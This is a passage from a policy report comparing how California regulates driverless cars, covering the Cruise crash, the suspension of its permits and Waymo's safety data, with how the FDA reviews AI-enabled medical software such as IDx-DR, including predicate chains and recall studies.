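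This partly reverses the 2017 decision. Two experts might still disagree about the same car, as the department once feared two testers would. But an expert who advises on an argument doesn't need a pass mark, because the department still makes the decision. The weakness is that the department "may" consult experts but doesn't have to. The rules also don't specify who would pay for the advice or what happens if the department rejects it.

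### The end of disengagement reports

California's 2014 testing rules required companies to report their disengagements every year. A disengagement is when a test car leaves autonomous mode, often because the driver takes over. In 2026 the department abolished the reports because it thought they hadn't provided meaningful insight into safety. They mixed dangerous failures with routine and precautionary takeovers, so a company that told its drivers to intervene at the first doubt could look worse than a less cautious competitor.

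The department was partly responsible for this. Its March 2017 proposal would have made companies report what type of incident each takeover had prevented, which might have helped readers tell near misses from ordinary caution. The department deleted that requirement after commenters objected that companies would have to speculate about events that never happened.

Companies must now report a narrower category of events each month. It covers every time a test driver took over because of a system failure, meaning a malfunction that stopped the system from driving reliably. Companies must report these takeovers even if a simulation suggests that nothing bad would have followed.

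This should produce cleaner data, but it gives the company more control over what counts. Suppose a car misjudges a cyclist's speed while all its sensors and programs are working as designed, and the driver brakes. The company might decide that nothing malfunctioned. The department could disagree, because the definition also covers degraded performance, but under this rule it might never hear about the takeover.

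### Objections and replies

The industry won many of its arguments over the 2026 rules. It collectively opposed expanding disengagement reports, and the department agreed that other measures were more closely connected to safety. The department also dropped a plan to license remote assistants individually and no longer asks for a written explanation of every hard-braking event.

The department's most important concession was to remove a requirement, in an earlier version of the rules, that a company send it a revised safety case within 10 business days of any material change. Commenters had said that the meaning of "material" was unclear and that the updates would be a burden. The department could have defined the word instead. A company now submits a description when it applies or when the department asks for one, so between applications the department may be relying on a safety case for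 software that the cars no longer run.

The department rejected commenters' complaint that its definition of a safety case went further than the one in UL 4600, a published safety standard for autonomous products, according to the legal blog Inside Global Tech. It also kept driverless trucks off most local roads with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour or less, because of the dangers around homes and schools, but dropped a requirement for truck companies to list every route. Even so, Inside Global Tech concludes that the rules leave the department substantial discretion over whether to grant a permit. The truck developer Kodiak welcomed the rules for providing clarity while maintaining oversight.

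Cities had less success with their main request, a say in where the cars could go. Two San Francisco transport agencies, the Municipal Transportation Agency and the County Transportation Authority, joined ten other local bodies in a letter on the 2017 proposal. The California DMV's summary of the comments does not name who made each one, but several asked for cities to have the power to decide where and when companies could test or deploy the cars. The department replied that the statute gives the approval decision to it alone.

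The 2017 proposal would have required companies to coordinate their driverless testing with local authorities. Manufacturers objected that this could mean dealing with hundreds of governments, and commenters also found the word "coordinate" unclear. The department instead required only a written notice of the roads, dates and hours of testing. In 2026 it accepted one proposal that local transport agencies, disability advocates and shuttle makers had supported. Public bodies and universities can now run autonomous shuttles that weigh less than 14,001 pounds and carry up to 15 people.

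## What happened once driverless cars had permission to operate?

A company that wants to charge for driverless taxi rides in California needs permission from two agencies. The DMV decides whether the cars can use public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates charter and limousine services, decides whether they can carry paying passengers. In the summer of 2023, two companies, Waymo and Cruise (majority-owned by General Motors), were running driverless cars in San Francisco under these rules. By the end of October, the DMV had suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Waymo kept its permits and now carries more than a million passengers a month in California.

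### The vote of August 2023

Cruise could already offer free rides in driverless cars anywhere in San Francisco at any hour, and it could charge fares in part of the city between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. It now wanted to charge fares throughout the city at all hours. According to the CPUC's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023), staff checked that Cruise's passenger safety plan covered every required topic, such as how riders find the right car and reach the company during a trip, and that the measures in it were reasonable. The commission's rules set no minimum standard for how well the cars had driven.

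The commission left the DMV to judge whether a vehicle can technically operate safely, on the grounds that the DMV has authority over that question. But the DMV had relied mainly on Cruise's own certifications and summary of its testing. Cruise therefore held permits from two agencies, neither of which had compared its cars' driving with a stated standard.

San Francisco's transport agencies objected. They had used 911 calls to count 92 unplanned stops in the last seven months of 2022, most of them by Cruise cars, and described cars blocking buses, driving over a fire hose and entering emergency scenes. Three days before the vote, the City and County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023) reported almost 600 incidents since driverless operations began. That was probably a fraction of the real number, because neither company disclosed its own count. The city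 wanted the commission to set measures of readiness, limit fleet growth and keep the cars out of downtown and rush hour.

The commission called the incidents concerning but described the city's reports as "anecdotes" that weren't robust enough to change its findings. It also rejected the city's estimate that Cruise cars had a much higher rate of injury collisions than human drivers. The estimate came from about 790,000 miles of driving, and the commission objected that extrapolating from so few miles to a national average created too much error. That was a fair criticism, but a small sample also can't support the commission's own conclusion that Cruise had "maintained a good safety record", for which it cited five collisions without injury under Cruise's deployment permit.

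John Reynolds, one of the commissioners who voted yes, said much the same in the CPUC (2023) announcement, writing that "we do not yet have the data to judge AVs" against human drivers. Reynolds had been Cruise's lawyer from 2019 to 2021, but he could legally vote because that work disqualified him for only a year.

The commission approved both companies' requests by three votes to one after six and a half hours of public comment (Mission Local, 2023). The fire department had logged 55 cases of cars interfering with its crews, and the dissenter, Genevieve Shiroma, wanted the companies to explain how they would keep their cars out of emergency scenes. She asked for a delay until November 1, by which time Cruise had lost its permit because of a crash. The delay might not have prevented that crash, because Cruise could have kept running its cars across the city without charging fares.

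### Half a fleet

A week after the vote, a Cruise car entered an intersection on a green light and collided with an emergency vehicle on its way to a call. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet while the agency investigated. Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 by night, according to KQED's *Cruise Robotaxi Fleet Will Be Halved After 2 Crashes in San Francisco*.

The DMV needed Cruise's agreement because the department's rules gave it no power to order a smaller fleet. The California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for state legislators, explains that the department could only suspend a permit, revoke it or leave it unchanged. Cruise had good reason to agree, since the DMV might otherwise have suspended its permit.

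### The collision of October 2

At about 9:30 p.m. on October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver in a Nissan struck a pedestrian who was crossing against the signal near Fifth and Market Streets. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, ran over her and stopped. It then began pulling over with her still underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

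The engineering firm Exponent reconstructed the crash for Cruise, and Cruise (2024) published a redacted version of the report. The pedestrian landed in the car's lane 0.78 seconds before the car reached her. To miss her entirely, the car would have had to brake at that instant, but it began braking about half a second later. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver probably couldn't have avoided her either. But an alert human would have known that the car had hit something, and would not have driven on without checking.

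The car drove on because of two errors. Its software lost track of the pedestrian and wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over instead of making an emergency stop. It was already in the outermost lane and could have stopped there, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so it kept driving to find a better place to stop. A camera showed the woman's legs throughout. The car stopped only when one of its wheels began turning at a different speed from the others.

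### What Cruise showed the regulators

Cruise staff met the DMV and the Highway Patrol the next day. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the video Cruise showed ended when the car first stopped, and its staff did not mention that the car had moved again. The DMV heard about the dragging from another government agency and received the full video on October 13.

Cruise replied that it had shown the whole video. Its boards hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The firm interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors and reviewed more than 205,000 documents, but didn't interview the regulators. It concluded that Cruise had probably played, or tried to play, the full 45-second video, and that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing it clearly. A forensic review couldn't establish which video the DMV saw.

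Cruise conceded that more than 100 of its employees knew about the dragging before the meetings with regulators, including some who briefed them, and did not mention it. This matters more than the dispute over the video. The employees planned to let the video "speak for itself" and answer questions. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and found no proof that anyone had set out to mislead them.

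Later findings about Cruise's dealings with NHTSA were harsher. Its written reports to the agency on October 3 and October 11 left out the dragging, although NHTSA had received the full video on the first of those dates. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to a criminal charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence a federal investigation (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). That admission makes an innocent explanation for the company's silence harder to accept, though it doesn't settle what the DMV saw on October 3.

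### Suspension and penalties

The California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing on October 24. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gives four grounds. The two that applied to deployment were that the cars' performance showed they were "not safe for the public's operation" and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The other two were that Cruise's conduct made its testing an unreasonable risk to the public and that safety required an immediate suspension. Cruise could still test with a driver on board.

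The first ground depends on a judgment that the department had not had to make so directly when it issued the permit. It inferred from a single crash that the cars "may lack the ability" to respond safely when a pedestrian is involved. One crash can prove that a particular fault exists, even though it is little evidence of a fleet's average crash rate. Every car running the same software presumably shared the fault.

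The suspension applied only in California, but Cruise grounded its driverless cars everywhere within days (Hull and Welch, 2023, *GM's Cruise grounds its entire fleet of driverless vehicles*). A month after the crash, it recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software (ABC7 News, 2024).

The fines came later and were small for a company of Cruise's size. The CPUC settled for $112,500, which Claims Journal (2024) describes as the maximum, at $7,500 for each of the 15 days that Cruise withheld information. Cruise had first offered $75,000. NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty in September 2024, and the criminal case added $500,000 and a three-year agreement that lets prosecutors revive the charge if Cruise breaks the terms. Cruise never regained permission to operate without a driver in California. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in late 2024.

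NHTSA's *Consent Order* required Cruise to report every 90 days on its material software updates, its known traffic violations, the measures it used to judge safety, and the thresholds at which it would expand or cut back its operations. A licensing agency would want all of this before it issued a permit. The 2018 application did not require the thresholds, and federal officials obtained them only after Cruise had broken the reporting rules.

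### What a better review would have found

The blocked streets were the most avoidable failure of review. The city was already reporting them in January 2023, and the companies presumably knew how often their cars had stopped. An agency could have required the companies to report how often this happened and made expansion depend on the numbers. Until 2026, the DMV didn't require companies to report stranded cars and learned of them from social media and the news.

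A careful reviewer might also have asked what a Cruise car did after hitting someone. Cruise would probably have given the sensible-sounding answer that the car pulled over after some side impacts and stopped at once after more serious ones. The reviewer could have objected that a car shouldn't move until a human had checked underneath it, but would almost certainly not have predicted that this car would mistake a person under its wheels for a side impact while using a map with a mislabelled lane. An application also couldn't have shown how Cruise would treat its regulators after a serious crash.

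The DMV has taken formal action against only one other driverless car company, Pony.ai. In October 2021 one of its test cars hit a road divider and a traffic sign. A diagnostic program had wrongly flagged a harmless rounding difference as an error in the car's location and shut down the driving system, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds. The DMV quickly withdrew the company's permit, then let the company operate again with a safety driver. NHTSA found that Pony.ai had fixed the code immediately, and agreed that the three affected cars could return to the road. A reviewer reading a description of the system would almost certainly have missed this bug, but might have exposed the danger by asking the obvious question of what the car does when its driving system shuts down.

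A more predictable event, a power cut, caused Waymo's worst night in San Francisco. On December 20, 2025, traffic signals went out across much of the city, and Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one waited on hold for 53 minutes. The mayor eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive to demand that the cars leave the streets. Waymo has since updated its software to handle dark signals better.

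By then Waymo had driven more than 61 million miles in California since the start of 2023, but a reviewer could have asked about a power cut without any of that experience, because traffic lights fail in every city. The important questions were how many cars would need human help at the same time and how many people Waymo had on duty to give it.

### Penalties between nothing and a ban

Rules California adopted in April 2026 give the DMV the powers it lacked when it asked Cruise to shrink its fleet. The department can now limit the number of cars, ban them from certain areas or types of road, ban them in certain weather or at certain hours, or require a person on board. A company can ask the department to lift a restriction by submitting data that show how it has fixed the problem. The department can also demand information about a particular incident and act against a company that doesn't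 answer.

Under the old rules, if the department thought a company was somewhat too risky, it had to choose between a warning and a shutdown, which probably helps explain why it acted so rarely. But a smaller penalty isn't automatically easier to justify. Halving a fleet halves both the expected harm and the service, so the balance between them stays about the same. Restrictions work best when they target the danger. If most of the harm comes from cars stuck downtown at rush hour, barring them from downtown at those hours removes most of the harm and keeps most of the service. To choose such a restriction, the department needs to know where and when the cars fail, so the new monthly reports on stranded cars are as important as the penalties.

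The police also have a new, weaker power. Since 2026, an officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can issue a "notice of noncompliance" to its manufacturer. News reports often call this a ticket, but according to the legislators' briefing it carries no specified penalty. The company must forward the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer saw a clear danger. The police have no duty to send a copy, so the department could miss a violation if the company failed to pass the notice on. This is an odd design for a state that had just dealt with Cruise. In *Driverless cars can now get citations* (Rodriguez 2026), Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, says that a fine of several hundred dollars means little to a big company anyway, and that the effect depends on what happens with the information.

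Other changes respond to the 2023 complaints and the power cut. From July 2026, companies must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds, and officials can order a fleet to leave or avoid an area during an emergency.

### Waymo's safety record

The case for letting these cars operate is strong and rests mainly on Waymo's crash record. Kristofer Kusano, John Scanlon and colleagues (2025), all Waymo employees, compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*. They took Waymo's crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA, and human crashes from police records in the same areas. They left freeways out of the human figures because Waymo's passengers travelled almost entirely on surface streets, and they adjusted those figures to reflect the parts of each city where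 Waymo's cars drove most. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than the human benchmark, 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections.

*Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (2024), which Luigi Di Lillo of the insurer Swiss Re wrote with Waymo employees, found similar results by counting liability claims over 25.3 million miles. Human drivers would be expected to generate about 78 claims for property damage and 26 for bodily injury over that distance, while Waymo had nine and two. An injured person or their insurer files the claim, so the count doesn't depend on the company's willingness to report a crash.

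Waymo helped to write both studies, supplied the mileage figures and chose where its cars would drive. Human crash records miss many minor collisions, so researchers have to estimate how many. The estimate for serious injuries rests on very few Waymo crashes and has a wide margin of error. Neither study covers enough miles to measure deaths, and neither counts the harm when a stationary car delays a fire engine. Still, the differences are too large for modest errors in the human benchmark to explain. Waymo's cars very probably injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do on the same streets.

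It's harder to credit the DMV's permit, because Cruise held the same kind of permit for the same city under the same rules. The two companies also had different plans for growth. Two weeks before the August 2023 vote, Cruise's chief executive said San Francisco could handle "several thousand" of its cars, while Waymo said it would expand its fleet of 250 "in a very measured way". Waymo also reports lower injury rates than human drivers in Phoenix, although Arizona requires much less before a company starts operating.

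That suggests Waymo's record is due mainly to its own caution and engineering. California may have contributed in ways that are hard to measure. A company preparing for California's rules uses the same software in Arizona, and the suspension of Cruise showed every competitor that a bad crash and a misleading briefing could get its permits suspended. But these effects come mostly from the DMV's power to withdraw a permit, and a state can have that power without reviewing applications in advance.

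### States that asked for less

Arizona at first set almost no conditions on testing self-driving cars. In 2015 its governor ordered state agencies to support them, and companies could test without a special permit. In December 2016 Uber ran self-driving cars in San Francisco without California's testing permit. The DMV revoked the cars' registrations, and Uber trucked the cars to Arizona.

On March 18, 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (National Transportation Safety Board, 2019) reports that the car detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not accounted for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The safety driver was looking at a phone. The board named this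 distraction as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate safety management and Arizona's insufficient oversight among the contributing factors.

California's testing permit probably would not have saved her. Uber applied for the permit after all and received it in March 2017, a year before the crash. The permit required trained drivers with good records, but the DMV did not test whether the software could recognise a person outside a crosswalk. Under a stricter review of the kind the safety board later recommended, Uber would have had to explain how it kept its drivers attentive, and independent experts would have assessed its answer.

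Arizona had tightened its rules slightly two weeks before Herzberg died. A new order required companies running cars with nobody on board to state in writing that the cars could obey traffic law and reach a safe stop if the system failed. The order didn't cover Uber's car, which had a driver. After the crash the governor suspended Uber's testing, and in 2021 the legislature wrote the requirement into law. Arizona still relies on companies' own statements before their cars operate and on the state's power to intervene afterwards.

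Texas went further in 2017, when it barred cities from regulating self-driving cars and let companies operate them without state approval if they met a few conditions, such as having insurance and a data recorder. In 2025, Senate Bill 2807 added an authorization for commercial driverless service. To get one, a company gives the Texas motor vehicle department a plan for emergency services and a signed statement that its vehicles can obey traffic law, record data and reach a safe stop. The department doesn't judge whether the evidence behind the statement is good enough, but it can suspend, restrict or revoke an authorization if the vehicles endanger the public. Texas therefore gained graduated penalties at about the same time as California, but it didn't adopt California's open-ended test of safety.

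### Tesla in two states

Tesla has offered rides in both Texas and California, so comparing the two helps show what a permit changes. It opened a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, before the state's new authorization law took effect, and did not need Texas to judge whether its cars were safe. At first, a Tesla employee rode in the front passenger seat. In January 2026, the company began giving some rides with no employee in the car.

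Tesla started a similar-looking service in the San Francisco Bay Area in the summer of 2025, with a human in the driver's seat. It had a charter permit from the CPUC, which covers ordinary chauffeured cars, and a DMV permit for testing with a driver. Neither permit allows it to carry the public without a driver. In June 2026 the briefing for California's legislators described Waymo as the only autonomous vehicle company with a deployment permit.

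The permit affects both whether there is a driver and what the state learns. To move to driverless testing in California, Tesla would have to log the required test miles and describe its safety case. It had reported no autonomous test miles there from 2020 through 2024. Texas had no comparable requirement when the Austin service opened, and Tesla had the descriptions of its 2025 crashes redacted from NHTSA's public data as confidential business information.

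But the comparison can't show whether California's permit makes Tesla's passengers safer. The two services differ in size, roads and human supervision, and the human driver in California could prevent crashes however good the software is. Tesla also kept an employee in its Austin cars for about seven months when Texas law didn't require one, so some of its caution had another source, perhaps fear of lawsuits or of a crash like Cruise's. If Tesla applied for a California deployment permit with its Austin record, the DMV would have to decide without a benchmark whether that record was good enough.

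## How does the FDA decide that medical software is safe enough to sell?

The FDA has a benchmark for judging most medical software, because the maker compares its program with a similar product already on sale. California gave its motor vehicle department no such benchmark for driverless cars. Comparing a program with an earlier product makes the reviewer's job much easier, but the comparison is only as reliable as the evidence for that earlier product.

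### Three routes to market

Devices in all three of the FDA's risk classes are subject to general controls, such as registering the device, keeping records and following good manufacturing practice, and these are usually enough for class I. Class II devices also need special controls, which are requirements for one type of device, such as a performance standard or a patient registry. Class III is mainly for devices that support life or could pose an unreasonable risk, and for which the agency doesn't know enough to write adequate controls.

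A new type of device automatically starts in class III, however low its risk, according to *The 510(k) Program* (2014), the FDA's guide to its most common kind of review. The maker then needs full premarket approval unless it can use one of two easier routes: showing that the device is equivalent to an existing one, or asking the FDA to create a new category in a lower class (De Novo classification).

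The last column of this table comes from IntuitionLabs (2026), which tabulated the 1,614 entries on the FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices.

| Route | Which devices | What the maker must show | AI-enabled devices, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Those similar to a device already legally on sale | The new device is as safe and effective as the earlier one | 1,553 (96.2%) |
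| De Novo classification | New types with low or moderate risk | General or special controls give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness | 40 (2.5%) |
| Premarket approval | Class III | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, without relying on another device | 21 (1.3%) |

The FDA warns that its list isn't comprehensive, but a study described in AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* found the same 510(k) share, 96%, among the 1,430 devices authorised by the end of 2025. None of the devices on the list in September 2026 used generative AI or a large language model, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026). So the FDA's experience so far is with programs that do narrower jobs, such as marking a suspicious spot on a scan.

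### Is it as safe as that one?

Section 510(k) of the federal device law requires a maker to notify the FDA at least 90 days before it starts selling a device. The maker names an earlier device, called the predicate, and tries to show substantial equivalence, which means that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. The FDA guide takes reviewers through these questions in order:

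1. Is the predicate legally on the market? If not, the comparison fails.
2. Do the two devices have the same intended use? If not, they aren't equivalent.
3. Do they have the same technological characteristics? If so, the FDA clears the new device.
4. If the technology differs, do the differences raise different questions of safety and effectiveness? If so, the devices aren't equivalent.
5. If the questions are the same, has the maker used acceptable methods to answer them, and do the data show equivalence?

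A reviewer can get through all five without deciding how safe a device of this kind ought to be. The FDA relies partly on its earlier conclusion that the predicate was safe enough. In the guide, it calls the predicate a "proxy" and says that a predicate is no longer an adequate one if a new use raises dangers that nobody considered before.

The decision depends heavily on what counts as a different question. One of the FDA's examples is a knee implant with a new coating. Reviewers need to know whether the body tolerates the coating and whether the implant stays fixed in the bone. The old coating raised the same questions, so the comparison can go ahead. In another example, a laser replaces the mechanical cutter in a tool for dissecting embryos. The laser produces heat, which raises a safety question that the cutter didn't, so the FDA would find the two devices not equivalent.

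By the same logic, a neural network can be equivalent to a much simpler program. If both look for tumours on X-rays, a reviewer can ask the same questions about each, such as how many tumours it misses and how many false alarms it raises. But a neural network can also fail in ways the older program could not, for instance by picking up on a mark that one hospital's scanner leaves on its images. The reviewer has to decide whether that raises a new question or is a new cause of an old kind of error, and the guide leaves a lot of room for judgement.

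The FDA seldom stops a device at this point. According to the guide, the agency rarely refuses a device for raising different questions, and about 10% of all refusals are due to a new intended use. Many of the others are presumably due to inadequate data, and those makers can apply again with more data.

To follow the "least burdensome" rule, the FDA asks for data in steps. It starts with a description of the device, moves on to laboratory tests if the description isn't enough, and requests studies in patients only if other methods aren't enough. In 2014, the office that reviewed most devices was asking for clinical data in fewer than 10% of 510(k) submissions. But the guide mentions that software may need studies in patients if a change affects how it analyses someone's anatomy or physiology.

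### IDx-DR, a program with no predicate

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, so people with diabetes need regular eye screening. The program IDx-DR analyses photographs of a patient's retinas and recommends that the doctor either refer the patient to an eye specialist or screen again in 12 months. It was the first device the FDA authorised to make a screening decision without a clinician also interpreting the image, according to Retinal Physician's *FDA Approves First AI Device to Detect Diabetic Retinopathy*.

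No predicate existed for such a product, so its maker, IDx, applied for De Novo classification in January 2018. The FDA granted the request 89 days later and explained its reasons in a decision summary, which Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces in full.

IDx enrolled 900 adults with diabetes at 10 primary care clinics. None had a previous diagnosis of retinal disease. The camera operators had never photographed eyes before and received four hours of training, which made the test fairly realistic for an ordinary clinic. A professional photographer then took more detailed images with a different camera. Three expert readers graded these images without seeing the program's results, and the majority grade counted as the correct answer.

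The company had set its targets in advance, partly to meet the FDA's requirements. The results cover the 819 participants for whom both the program and the readers produced an answer:

| | Target | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (share of patients with more than mild disease whom the program caught) | 85.0% | 87.4% (173 of 198) | 81.9% to 92.9% |
| Specificity (share of the other patients whom it correctly cleared) | 82.5% | 89.5% (556 of 621) | 86.9% to 93.1% |

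The program easily met its target for specificity, but only narrowly met its 85% target for sensitivity. The confidence interval for sensitivity extends below 85%, so the true rate could be under the target. These figures exclude another 73 participants who completed the study, 35 of whom had no complete grading from the readers. If all 35 had the disease, sensitivity would have been 80.7%. That assumption is deliberately harsh, since only about a quarter of the other participants had the disease.

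The program missed 25 of the 198 patients who had more than mild disease. The FDA judged this risk acceptable because the disease progresses slowly, so the program could catch missed cases at later screenings, and because doctors already advise people with diabetes to see an eye specialist every year. It weighed the risk against the benefit of screening more people in ordinary clinics.

Part of this reasoning is weaker than it looks. People who don't see an eye specialist gain the most from screening at a primary care clinic, but they are also the least likely to have a specialist catch the program's mistake. Screening them again may not help much until the disease gets worse, because the program will probably repeat a mistake if the eye hasn't changed. In a separate study that tested 24 people 10 times each, it gave the same result every time for 23 of them. A better argument for the FDA's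 decision is that the program caught everyone in the trial whose retinopathy had reached a more advanced grade. The cases it missed were mostly milder, which leaves more time for a later screening to find them.

Even so, the FDA's review was much more demanding than the one California gave Cruise. IDx had to commit to numerical targets, test the program with the kind of people who would use it and compare its answers with those of independent experts. The FDA could ask for this partly because the task was narrow. Each patient either had more than mild disease or didn't, and about a quarter of the participants had it, so a few hundred people were enough to measure the error rate. Fatal car crashes are far too rare for a trial of that size to measure how often they happen.

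### What later products had to match

When the FDA grants a De Novo request, it also writes the special controls for later products of the same type. For retinal diagnostic software, the maker must:

- describe its algorithms fully and analyse how the software could fail;
- test the program under realistic conditions, and report its sensitivity and specificity with confidence intervals;
- provide a training programme for users and test whether it works;
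- write a protocol that defines which later changes could significantly affect safety;
- warn doctors not to use the program to look for other diseases.

The FDA added these controls to its permanent regulations in 2022, with the order *Medical Devices; Ophthalmic Devices; Classification of the Retinal Diagnostic Software Device*. The regulations require later makers to measure how often their programs are right, but don't include the targets of 85% and 82.5% or any other minimum score. Reviewers have to decide whether a new program's results are close enough to the predicate's.

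IDx-DR could now serve as the predicate for similar products, as BioCentury's *AI diagnostic software gets FDA approval for diabetic retinopathy* noted at the time. IDx, now called Digital Diagnostics, received clearance for a later version in June 2021, according to Innolitics. Another version, *IDx-DR v2.3*, has followed. In November 2022 the FDA cleared a competing program from AEYE Health, which Innolitics says looks for the same disease in the same group of patients and works with the same camera. Because IDx-DR was the first product in the category, AEYE's comparison presumably leads back to it, directly or through another program.

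### Can a chain of predicates drift?

A device that the FDA clears through 510(k) can become the predicate for the next one. Critics often argue that a long chain of small, acceptable changes can end in a product very different from anything that was thoroughly tested. The first device in the chain may also never have had an individual review, because a predicate can be a device that was on sale before May 28, 1976, when Congress created the present system.

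Performance could slip from one product to the next because small trials can miss real differences. Suppose one program catches 87% of patients with a disease and its successor catches 82%. If each is tested on 198 diseased patients, as IDx-DR was, the two trials have only a 28% chance of showing a statistically significant difference. A reviewer who looked only for significant differences would usually accept the successor. Three such steps would lower the detection rate from 87% to 72%, even though each product looked equivalent to the one before. The comparison itself would not prevent this decline, but it is a bad case rather than a forecast, because makers also improve their products and a careful reviewer would notice a poor score.

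The FDA has rules that limit drift. A maker can't borrow the intended use of one device and the technology of another, which is called a split predicate. At least one predicate must pass the questions about both use and technology by itself. The FDA also demands more evidence as the differences between a new device and its predicate grow, and it can raise its demands for a whole type of device after a pattern of injuries or bad results. In a later draft guidance on when a submission needs clinical data, the FDA described a commitment to "strengthen and modernize" the 510(k) programme.

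These rules don't fully answer the criticism, because they apply to the difference between a new device and its predicate. A maker that always picks a recent predicate can keep that difference small even as its devices become less and less like the original. A minimum score in the special controls would fix the problem for diagnostic software, since every product would have to meet the same standard.

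*Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review* (Shapiro, 2014) called 510(k) the right approach for most medical devices. At that time, about 98% of the devices that needed a review went through it. Full approval for all of them would be slow and expensive, and would add very little safety for a product like a slightly different thermometer. That argument is persuasive for products whose designs and failures engineers understand well. It's weaker for software that learns from data, because a small change in the training data can alter the software's answers in ways that a comparison of specifications won't reveal.

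The retinal software shows that 510(k) can work better than its critics suggest. The De Novo decision that created its category requires every maker to supply its own clinical results, instead of relying on those of an earlier device. If a category began with a device that nobody had tested on patients, the FDA may have no comparable requirement to enforce.

### What recalls can tell us

If the FDA clears too many poorly tested programs, some of the faults should appear after sale. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (JAMA Health Forum, 2025), Lee, Kramer and colleagues looked for them in the FDA's recall database. They sorted 950 AI-enabled devices by the clinical validation reported in the FDA's public summaries: none, a test on existing data, or a prospective trial, which follows new patients.

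Of the 950 devices, 60 (6.3%) had been recalled at least once. The researchers counted each pairing of a recall number with a device as one recall event, so a device could have several, and the 60 devices had 182 in total. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of these events. After the researchers adjusted for the type of company, the medical specialty and whether the clearance came before 2020, devices with no reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

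In the study's survival analysis, which allows for different lengths of follow-up, an AI device's estimated chance of a first recall was 3.4% within one year of clearance, 6.5% within three and 8.2% within five. The risk was highest in the first year, at roughly twice the yearly risk over the next two. These estimates are a better guide than the study's most widely noticed finding, that 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for all 510(k) devices. Many of the AI devices were new, and any recall of a device that has been on sale for only a year must be an early one.

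It's harder to say why validation matters. A company that skips clinical tests may sell worse software, or it may be careless in other ways that also lead to recalls. The researchers saw only the public summaries, so some companies may have run tests that the summaries left out. The study also found that publicly traded companies had much higher odds of a recall, and suggested that investor pressure might lead to hurried launches. Another possible explanation is that large companies have more customers, who find more faults.

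A company may recall a program to fix a fault that hospital staff noticed before it affected anyone, so a recall doesn't prove that the program caused harm. Software can also cause harm without being recalled. If a program misses a tumour, the doctor may never learn that the software was at fault, and the company will have no reason to recall it. A low recall rate is therefore only weak evidence that these devices are safe.

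A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it "is not able to confirm" the study's numbers, but was committed to ensuring that patients have safe and effective devices. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren and Caiani, 2026) later examined 903 devices and similarly found that those with missing information about clinical studies were more likely to be recalled. It also estimated that incorrect use of a device roughly tripled the risk of recall, but the plausible range ran from almost no effect to a tenfold increase (hazard ratio 3.33, 95% credible interval 0.97 to 10.71). The two studies drew on much the same population of devices, so their findings aren't fully independent.

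Lee and colleagues proposed that the FDA require prospective testing or grant clearances that expire unless the maker supplies more evidence. An expiring clearance seems especially suitable for software, because a program that hospitals already use can collect evidence quickly. But the FDA would have to be willing to remove a product that doctors had come to rely on, and the maker would have a strong incentive to argue for an extension.

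### Reviewers outside the agency

The FDA has long used outside reviewers, under a programme created by a 1997 law. The programme lets accredited organisations carry out the main review of a 510(k) submission and recommend a decision, but the FDA makes the final decision. The reviewers have something definite to assess because the submission compares the device with a predicate. By contrast, California abandoned its plan for outside testers of driverless cars in 2017, partly because it couldn't write criteria for them to use.

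A maker doesn't have to use an outside reviewer, and the programme covers only the types of device on the FDA's *List of Devices for Third Party Review*. If it does use one, it chooses the organisation and pays the fee, which is an obvious conflict of interest. The FDA's *Third Party Review Organization Performance Report* (2026) gives the results for submissions from October 2022 to March 2026:

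| Outcome | Submissions |
|---|---|
| Outside reviewer recommended clearance | 233 |
| Outside reviewer recommended refusal | 0 |
| FDA cleared the device | 203 |
| FDA found the device not equivalent | 9 |
| Withdrawn, deleted or closed in another way | 21 |

The outside reviewers may not approve everything, even though they made 233 favourable recommendations and no unfavourable ones. They work with the maker to fix problems before they send the file to the FDA, and a company with a hopeless application may give up at that stage. The FDA's own decisions are better evidence of how good the reviews are. The agency refused about 4% of the applications it ruled on, and it sent 64 requests for more information across the 233 submissions. The outside reviewers were therefore missing some things that the agency considered important, so the FDA's second review was useful.

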